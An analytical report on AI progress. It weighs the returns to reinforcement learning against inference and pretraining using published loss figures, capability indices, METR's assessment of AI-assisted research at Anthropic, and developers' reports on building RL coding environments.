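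OpenAI's training curve also doesn't hold answer length fixed. OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 used "an additional order of magnitude" of both training compute and inference-time reasoning. If models further along the curve wrote longer answers, their higher scores include some of the gain from inference, and RL at a fixed length would have a lower slope than the curve suggests. But a developer deciding whether to train further cares about the combined gain, minus the cost of the longer answers.

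The exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 also applies only where the weaker model can use more tokens productively. If it applied everywhere, a model with almost no RL could match one with 10,000 times more by writing answers 100 times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that extra inference is often cheaper than more RL on tasks a model can already solve that way. But it adds that more RL also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not complete with any amount of inference, including many of METR's software tasks. The slopes therefore can't be used to compare the costs of RL and inference on these tasks.

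### Better recipes and falling costs

Epoch AI also questions whether the slope from 2024 still applies, citing a study of RL scaling in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of standard GRPO on comparable benchmarks. That study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over. If it did, RL's slope would match that of inference on OpenAI's chart, and the 10,000 figure would fall to about 100.

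OpenAI probably had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the training bill. Since then, developers have improved their tasks and environments and extended RL beyond mathematics and programming. An AIME curve doesn't measure the gains from that broader training. A developer who used ten times more compute to train on browsing, spreadsheets and repository repairs might improve a model a great deal while barely raising its mathematics score. Applying the o1 slope to research engineering is therefore risky. It could understate the returns, or overstate them if long coding tasks benefit less from added compute.

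The cost of results that once required long answers has also fallen. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the overall cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

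Prices have fallen partly because smaller models are trained to imitate larger ones, and also because of shorter reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds rapid price declines on software-engineering benchmarks, and attributes some of them to economic forces as well as efficiency. Falling prices therefore only partly reflect technical progress. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, which tend to be more brittle.

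These declines weaken the claim that inference costs are a lasting burden, but they do not show that RL compute is more productive. They also help least at the frontier, where a laboratory wants the most capable model now. A research team can wait a year for cheaper bug fixes, but it has to pay the current price if it wants AI to run its next experiments.

A model may also give a longer answer simply because the task is larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring AI spending as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same job. If a model completes a task twice as long for twice the cost, that fraction stays the same and AI becomes no less competitive with human labour. If it can complete the longer task only by spending a much larger fraction of the human cost, the gain comes from the kind of inference scaling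 that worries Ord.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first type, with some exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post illustrates the distinction with invented data, so it doesn't show how much progress was of each type. The distinction still matters a great deal for research engineering, because an agent that writes a training script, runs it and investigates a failure has to produce more tokens than one answering an AIME question, however efficiently it works. Its longer transcript doesn't in itself show that RL was a poor use of compute.

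### Improving beyond the lengths used in training

Until recently, the range of useful answer lengths seems to have depended closely on RL. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that o1 and R1 probably stopped improving once they used as much compute on a task as they had used per task during training. If so, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task would gain nothing from using a million.

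Tillman uses the term "compute extrapolation" for continued improvement beyond that point. The threshold N is defined so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use at most N FLOP each, which keeps a few unusually long tasks from distorting the measure. The ceiling of a model's extrapolation is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope is the model's gain beyond N divided by the gain the earlier curve predicts. For example, if the earlier curve predicts a rise from 60% to 80% and the model reaches 70%, the slope is 0.5.

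On this account, laboratories began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. It probably works best where a model can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. A model debugging a training run can sometimes see such progress, for example when the loss starts falling again, but it rarely can when judging a research direction.

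Extrapolation could raise the return on RL compute considerably. A model that learns on shorter attempts and keeps improving on longer ones avoids much of the compute needed to train on long rollouts, although users still pay for the longer answers. Extrapolation also makes public curves harder to interpret, because outsiders do not know how long the training attempts were. They cannot tell whether a gain at a million tokens required RL at that length or came from extrapolation.

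### When RL compute caught up with pretraining

If RL compute could grow quickly because it was a small part of training, its growth had to slow once it became a large part. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, released four months apart. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that at this pace RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

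The starting point was uncertain, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much RL compute o1 used. The forecast relied on comparable models:

| Model | Estimated RL compute (FLOP) | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 10²³ | Less than 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Less than 10²⁰ | Less than 0.01% |

The Nvidia and Microsoft models had first learned from reasoning examples written by other models, so their low totals are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier. Even the estimate for DeepSeek is uncertain, because the figures Wolfe quotes put RL for R1-Zero at only 3.75% of pretraining. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching that level from the R1 estimate requires a 170-fold increase, which would take 7 to 11 months if RL compute grew tenfold every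 three to five months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to raise RL spending from around a million dollars to hundreds of millions and beyond.

Epoch AI also gave reasons why growth might stall sooner, including a shortage of suitable problems and the cost of experiments to find out what to train on. For at least one company, however, convergence came sooner than forecast. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which RL compute looked about equal to pretraining compute. In November 2025, Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were not far off. The company-wide SemiAnalysis estimate suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone well past it.

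At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four months, and a millionfold increase would take ten years. The rapid growth that produced the o1 and o3 curves was therefore a one-time opportunity, whichever estimate of the slope is right.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw no very large jumps in software ability from the large increases in RL, despite having seen reasonable arguments that they might bring one. Progress did speed up, as measured by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record.

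Progress also hasn't visibly slowed since RL became expensive. In November 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the frontier's slope on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and then stayed about constant. OpenAI's models drove that change. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate in this way until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents speeding up AI development, but nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale RL caused it, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

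If so, RL brought each company a lasting increase in its rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains would fade once RL matched pretraining. But both companies also kept changing their base models, data and methods. An index slope measures progress per year, and total compute was growing, so steady annual progress is compatible with falling returns to each additional unit of RL compute.

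## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures show

The o1 and o3 curves do not show whether OpenAI's base models were improving at the same time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), which gives the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different capability scores, the difference probably comes from something other than better next-token prediction.

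### What each company measured

Pachocki describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing one process, which is training a compressor on a very large body of data. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a program can store a token in −log₂ p bits if the model assigned it probability p. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by how well they compress text. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

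OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase and was held out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that OpenAI measured 13 models on this fixed set. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

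At these losses, the typical probability assigned to the correct token is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76. If all three split the code into the same tokens, the third model could compress it into about 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so a lower figure at one company does not mean a better base model. One codebase may be more repetitive than the other. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude's Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even that comparison is rough, because the same improvement in a model could lower its loss more on one codebase than on the other.

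A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can also distort comparisons between one company's models. Suppose a model's penalties on a file add up to 9,000. If the tokenizer splits the file into 10,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits it into 9,500 longer tokens, the loss rises to about 0.95, even though the model predicts the file as well as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected its figures for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If it didn't, the figures may understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

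OpenAI also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's loss. That may be true for its models and its test set, but it is not true in general. In the RLP experiments, Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded a small model for reasoning that made the next token more probable, and the model improved.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

Anthropic's capability index (AECI) combines internal and external benchmarks through item response theory, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. This statistical method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so it can score models that have not all taken the same tests. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for a mathematics index, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

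P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes them comparable with its own general index, the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also has a score of 130 on Anthropic's index, so 20 points is probably close to the gap between those two models.

oaoage gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

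| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, but its loss was only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning RL, had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that rate, a 0.002 drop in loss would add about 0.7 points, or 3% of o3's gain. o3 also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite a clearly worse loss.

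Epoch AI's public index gives similar results, with o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. The 90% interval for o3 has an upper bound of 148.5. Anthropic's index gives o1 almost the same score but shows a larger gain from o1 to o3, at 6.5 points instead of 4.4.

The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit the SemiAnalysis claim that OpenAI built all three on one base model, but don't prove it, because two different models can have the same average loss. The small difference for o3 could come from further training on code, or from rounding and noise. The Claude figures similarly support Ord's assumption that Sonnet 3.7 started from much the same base model as Sonnet 3.6, which makes his estimate of the gain from RL at a fixed answer length more credible.

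OpenAI's flat period lasted well beyond o3, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

### What the gains cost

The table has no compute column, so it can't directly show how much capability each unit of compute added. Ord's illustration, in which RL compute rose from 1% of pretraining compute for o1 to 10% for o3, allows a rough calculation. The calculation below assumes that GPT-4.5 used only twice as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, which probably overstates how much capability each unit of pretraining compute added.

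| Step | AECI gain | Added compute, as a share of GPT-4o's pretraining | Points per added 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 | 1% | 15.5 |
| o1 to o3 | 6.5 | 9% | 0.7 |
| A further tenfold increase in RL, if it also gave 6.5 points | 6.5 | 90% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 10 | 100% | 0.1 |

On these assumptions, raising the index took far less compute with RL than with pretraining in 2024 and early 2025, but RL would lose that advantage at about the point where RL compute matched pretraining compute. The exact point depends on guesses about both kinds of compute. The calculation also attributes every difference between o1 and GPT-4o to RL, including any fine-tuning on worked examples, and leaves out the resources used for experiments.

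No model in the table combines GPT-4.5's lower loss with reasoning RL on o3's scale. If the two gains added up, such a model would score 127 + 22 + 10 = 159. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues suggest that it might score higher, because models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so comparing those two models would measure what later post-training added to a stronger base model. That comparison would not isolate the effect of RL, because OpenAI changed many other things between the two releases.

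### What else could explain the gap

o1 and o3 write far more than GPT-4o before answering, and the index does not hold answer length fixed, so much of their 15.5 and 22 points depends on extra inference compute. The table therefore measures the combined effect of RL and longer answers.

Post-training also includes more than RL for reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a similar loss, although neither had a reasoning mode. Better instruction data, distillation or ordinary RL could each explain the rise. Some of the 7-point gap between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet may likewise come from general improvements that Anthropic would have made without RL for reasoning.

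Equal loss on a company's own code also doesn't guarantee equal base models. One model could know more chemistry or have seen more long documents and still predict code no better. Mid-training adds uncertainty because a developer could measure loss before or after it. One of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a safety limit is that developers can shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be very capable in every other respect.

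The choice of benchmarks also favours RL. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, and that all three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The best description of progress on those measures was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Epoch AI cautions that reasoning tokens, heavier RL and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other, so the timing cannot show which of them caused the speed-up.

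WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, was the exception: a single straight line fitted its progress best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on this set-up, but the benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break in the trend. Still, training small models on unfamiliar data is closer to research engineering than a mathematics contest is. The 22-point gain for o3 may therefore overstate how much RL had improved models' research engineering by 2025.

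### How fast open models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov, who works at the research group Aether, used models whose weights anyone can download to estimate how much capability rises without better pretraining loss. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text from after every model's knowledge cutoff, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a straight-line formula:

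ECI = constant + α × (base-model loss) + β × (release date)

Among models with the same loss, capability rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the coefficient β, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast.

This share is much smaller than in OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025, when nearly all the improvement came at a fixed loss. The difference makes sense because OpenAI was adding reasoning RL to a base model that hardly changed, while open developers were improving both pretraining and RL. The estimate also leaves out the jump from introducing reasoning, because all 19 models could already reason.

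The 52% is an indirect measure of RL's contribution. A 2026 model might score higher than a 2025 model with the same loss because its developer distilled a stronger model or let it write longer answers. In the regression, gains that depended on both stages also count toward pretraining, for instance if a better base model made RL more productive. Ivanov reports that simple changes of method had little effect on the result. More drastic ones, such as using only one laboratory's models, could have a larger effect, though 52% stayed within the error bars of every alternative. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to closed models.

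If it did carry over, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Kaplan argues that a limit might even be dangerous, because it would push developers towards RL. This assumes that RL can substitute for pretraining to a considerable extent, which o3's lead over GPT-4.5 supports.

### OpenAI's rapid fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's base models began to improve faster in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the published losses and found that the slope changed in February. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

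The ratio of seven depends heavily on the slow period before the break. Most of the earlier decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when loss fell by 0.08. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, it fell by less than 0.01. The fit is also loosely constrained, because it uses two lines and a movable break to describe only about a dozen points, few of them after February.

OpenAI's progress accelerated less when measured by its lowest loss to date. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025, and later models up to GPT-5.2 did not improve on that. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4.5, the record fell by 0.114, or 0.04 to 0.05 a year depending on which GPT-3.5 release is the starting point. If the record was 0.76 by November 2026, it had fallen by another 0.116 in 21 months, or 0.066 a year. That is only about 1.3 to 1.7 times the earlier rate, although GPT-5.5's similarity to GPT-4.5 suggests that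 most of the later fall happened quickly, near the end of the period.

Forecasts depend heavily on the rate of decline in loss after February 2026. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach that range in five or six months at the post-February rate, or in 11 to 15 months at 0.066 a year.

#### Repaired pretraining and stored improvements

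gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, proposes what its author calls the null hypothesis to beat. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research progress arriving together. With pretraining working again, OpenAI could also use computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run of three to four months, or for several that overlapped.

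This account explains why the break is so sharp and why loss had barely moved before it. It also fits the modest acceleration in OpenAI's record loss. GPT-4.5 fits less well, since it shows that OpenAI could train a better base model in early 2025. Perhaps that model was too expensive to use widely, and OpenAI only later found cheaper ways to reach the same loss. On gw's account, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements.

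#### More compute

Raschka regrets that OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates instead of training FLOP, because nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs. GPT-4.5 allows a rough check. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and reaching 0.76 would take about four more drops of that size. If each drop required only three times as much compute as the one before, four would require about 80 times as much. But at the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, training compute would increase only about 11-fold in 21 months.

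More compute alone therefore looks insufficient. Assuming that each step takes the same multiple of compute also probably understates the compute needed, because further reductions in loss usually take larger multiples. OpenAI could have exceeded the industry's average growth by using a backlog of chips, but it probably also needed better methods or data.

#### AI-assisted research

OpenAI's own models may have helped its researchers find improvements faster. If so, the steep decline could continue or accelerate as the models improve, a very different forecast from gw's.

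The timing is evidence against this as the cause of the break. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) discusses OpenAI's report on its researchers' use of AI. Their use of coding tools and tokens rose about tenfold between July and November 2026, well after loss began to fall quickly. Lines of code per contributor rose perhaps eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. The number of experiments is probably the most informative figure for pretraining research, because researchers have to test ideas in training runs. Researchers could still make discoveries faster by wasting fewer experiments, so the data weaken this explanation but don't rule it out.

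Pachocki also expects much of this effect to come in the future. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

#### A measurement artefact

Ord worries that the graph's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it as possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. A small set makes each point noisier, though noise alone is unlikely to produce a long run of falling losses.

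A more serious objection is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better at everything else. Ivanov's data weaken this objection, because losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly across the 19 open models, and the main result changed little whichever loss was used. But OpenAI may have shifted its data further towards code than open developers did, and only its losses on other text would show whether the objection applies to its models.

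The age of the test code could also affect the losses. OpenAI reports GPT-3.5's loss on its current evaluation set. If that set contains recent code, the code may use libraries and conventions that did not exist when OpenAI collected the older models' training data. Their later data would give newer models an advantage, but this should grow gradually and would not easily explain a sudden break.

The capability index gives another reason for caution. If every 0.028 fall in loss raised the index by 10 points, as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.156 a year would raise it by about 56 points a year before counting any gains from RL. The frontier trend that Epoch AI measured after reasoning models arrived was 14 points a year. nostalgebraist sees only one lasting acceleration in OpenAI's scores, in 2024.

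The relationship between loss and benchmark scores seen with GPT-4.5 may not apply to the newer models, or much of the recent fall in loss may do little for benchmark scores. Pretraining may also have sped up while the gains from RL slowed, which would keep the overall slope steady. The published figures cannot separate these possibilities, so the 2026 decline in loss is good evidence that pretraining can still improve but weak evidence of how much that improvement increased capability.

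### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine internal data that outsiders don't normally see. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. The team reviewed results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

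The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend.

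dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a combination also fits well. In that version, capability jumps with Mythos and then rises 1.63 times as fast as before. If the jump came from the model's size, then part of the apparent acceleration was a gain from pretraining. It would also be a one-time gain unless Anthropic kept moving to larger models.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it gives other factors a larger role in late 2025. Readers cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed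 up other developers.

#### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI assistance on this scale implies an effect on researchers much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that make each FLOP more useful, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If the two had contributed equally before and compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double overall progress. If methods had contributed two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

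Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, then assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important in finding better methods:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With no extra compute for experiments, improving methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra guesses that it currently requires about ten times as much, because easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic employees informally estimated about twelve times.

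The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. The calculation also assumes that AI assistance caused the doubling. If something else raised the rate of progress, researchers' productivity may have risen much less than tenfold.

### One speed-up at each company

nostalgebraist suspects that the something else was large-scale RL for reasoning. The argument rests on the number of accelerations as well as their timing. If reasoning RL had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI-assisted research had doubled it again in late 2025, a company that experienced both would now be moving about four times as fast as before. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic each show one approximate doubling, about a year apart. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster before its acceleration, so the same doubling let it overtake OpenAI.

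Anthropic's later acceleration also appears in Epoch AI's public index, so this reading doesn't depend on METR's redacted data or Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Matheus Popst had made a related argument about the 2024 acceleration, which came at least 18 months before coding agents helped researchers much. Popst suggests that developers were scaling up costly methods from very low levels, and that the resulting speed-up would be temporary.

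The loss table gives nostalgebraist some support. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, or 24 points a year, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic gained 10 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 15 a year. From METR's chart, dprkay derives a trend of 29 points a year for the past year, which is roughly double Anthropic's earlier rate and not far above OpenAI's during its own change to reasoning RL.

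The main difficulty with this explanation is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its acceleration. The explanation therefore requires a later and much larger expansion of RL. This is plausible, since RL spending across the industry was rising quickly, but the published figures do not give the expansion's date or size.

METR's finding on compute doesn't rule out the possibility that Anthropic moved more of its training compute from pretraining to RL while the total grew at its usual rate. Between o1 and o3, RL compute could grow tenfold with little effect on the total. By late 2025 RL was probably too large a part of training for that, but a shift between the two stages could still have mattered. According to Mowshowitz, METR had figures for RL and for training compute in each domain, so it may have checked this possibility. Cotra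 notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI assistance with most of the current acceleration are redacted.

The dates of the accelerations are also too imprecise to settle the question. Epoch AI dates the break in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the break in METR's time horizon to October. The accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic are a year apart, so an error of several months would be a large part of that gap, though it would matter little for a long-term trend.

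The two explanations for Anthropic's acceleration predict different things. If it came from expanding RL, progress should continue at the new rate or slow as RL becomes more expensive, just as OpenAI's index slope levelled off after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, each better model should speed up work on the next, and the slope should keep rising. OpenAI provides an early test because its researchers use comparable models. Grendel1209 argues that if AI assistance had nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, OpenAI should have accelerated about as visibly, and sees no sign of this in OpenAI's report on its research. OpenAI's loss figures, published a few days later, do show a sharp acceleration, but it was in pretraining and began months before the steepest growth in its researchers' use of AI.

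## What training reports say about reinforcement learning on coding environments

OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they run RL on coding tasks, but smaller developers are more open. Cursor, which makes a code editor, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, build their coding models by further training other companies' models, so they can sometimes compare scores before and after their own RL. Several Chinese laboratories explain how they build the tasks. Most of these reports also promote a product, and few state RL compute in FLOP.

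### Turning a repository into a task

Most coding tasks start as a pull request (a change that a programmer proposed to a repository) paired with the issue it was meant to fix. The Chinese company Zhipu AI collected such pairs for its model GLM-5 and filtered out the poor ones. Software then determined how to install each repository and which tests the official fix turned from failing to passing. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments built this way from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages.

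Most pull requests can't be turned into training tasks. SemiAnalysis reports that SWE-rebench, a public collection of 21,336 tasks, was built from 450,000 pull requests, a yield of less than 5%. It also reports that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Xiaomi had about 120,000 tasks for its model MiMo-V2-Flash, 30,000 of them with synthetic descriptions. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's automatic installer succeeded 70% of the time.

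Cursor gives the installation work to an earlier version of its own model, Composer. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes a procedure with two agents. The first reads the repository, proposes ten commands that should run in a working copy, and describes their expected output. The second receives three of those commands and tries to make them run, creating missing files or fake database tables if necessary. Cursor discards the environment after five failures, because a broken one can waste compute on attempts that cannot succeed. Composer 1.5 prepared environments for Composer 2 in this way, so RL on Composer 1.5 reduced the resources needed for RL on Composer 2.

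Developers can also create tasks without waiting for bug reports. In one method SemiAnalysis describes, a language model inserts bugs into working code, and those that break at least one test are kept. Cursor has agents delete a feature from a well-tested codebase while keeping the rest working. The task is then to reimplement the feature, which is scored with its original tests.

The tasks also need to be difficult but possible. Zhipu AI kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2, could. A stronger model's success shows that the problem has a solution. The developer of the strongest model can't use this check, so it has to rely more on people or on repeated attempts to separate hard tasks from faulty ones.

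### Running long attempts without idle chips

Every attempt runs in its own container, or sandbox. Xiaomi ran more than 10,000 containers at once, and the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reports tens of thousands. Cursor's system manages hundreds of thousands per cluster and can start more than 500 a second, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Much of this work runs on ordinary processors, and a count of training FLOP does not include it.

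Some attempts take far longer than others. If the system waits for a whole batch to finish, the slowest attempt leaves most chips idle. Developers therefore use asynchronous RL, in which some chips generate attempts continuously while others learn from the finished ones. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, explain how Cognition divides its chips. Neither group waits for the other when

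learning chips / generating chips = (1 + r) × s_roll / s_train

Here s_roll is the number of tokens a generating chip generates per second, s_train is the number a learning chip processes per second, and r is the number of new input tokens, such as test output, for each token the model generates. If a learning chip is ten times as fast as a generating chip and r is 1, the ratio is 0.2, or five generating chips for every learning chip. This is close to the split in Microsoft's largest RL job.

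Asynchronous training creates a different kind of waste. The model may change several times during a long attempt, so the attempt's early steps come from an outdated version. Zhipu AI discards attempts whose oldest steps are too outdated, as well as attempts that failed because the sandbox crashed. If crashes leave half or fewer of a task's attempts usable, it discards all attempts at that task. Cursor keeps attempts more up to date by loading new weights into the model partway through.

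Better software can save a lot of compute. Training samples in agentic RL often begin with the same text, and *psRL* (2026) reports that avoiding repeated work on those shared beginnings increased training throughput by up to 5.2 times. Over three months, Baronio and colleagues made Cognition's training steps six times faster, after adjusting for batch size, partly by generating text at lower numerical precision. Such improvements let a developer run many more attempts per chip-hour without changing how much the model learns from each one.

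RL can also use chips that are far apart. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes training across three continents. Cursor sends only the weight changes between sites, a few gigabytes per update for a model with about a trillion parameters. A developer can therefore add RL compute without finding it all in one data centre.

### Learning from a result that comes at the end

Each of Composer's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens but gets only one main score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final score, so ordinary RL does little to correct it.

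To correct a mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint where it occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to better match those probabilities without the hint. This gives feedback on every token of that turn and doesn't require a stronger model as a teacher. But a person or program must identify what went wrong, which is easy for a missing tool and much harder for a poor choice of experiment.

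An attempt at a task can also grow too long for a model to read at once. *Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes training Composer to summarise its own work and continue from the summary. The final reward applies to both the summaries and the code, so training discourages summaries that lose important information. Summarising lets the model practise tasks that take hundreds of actions.

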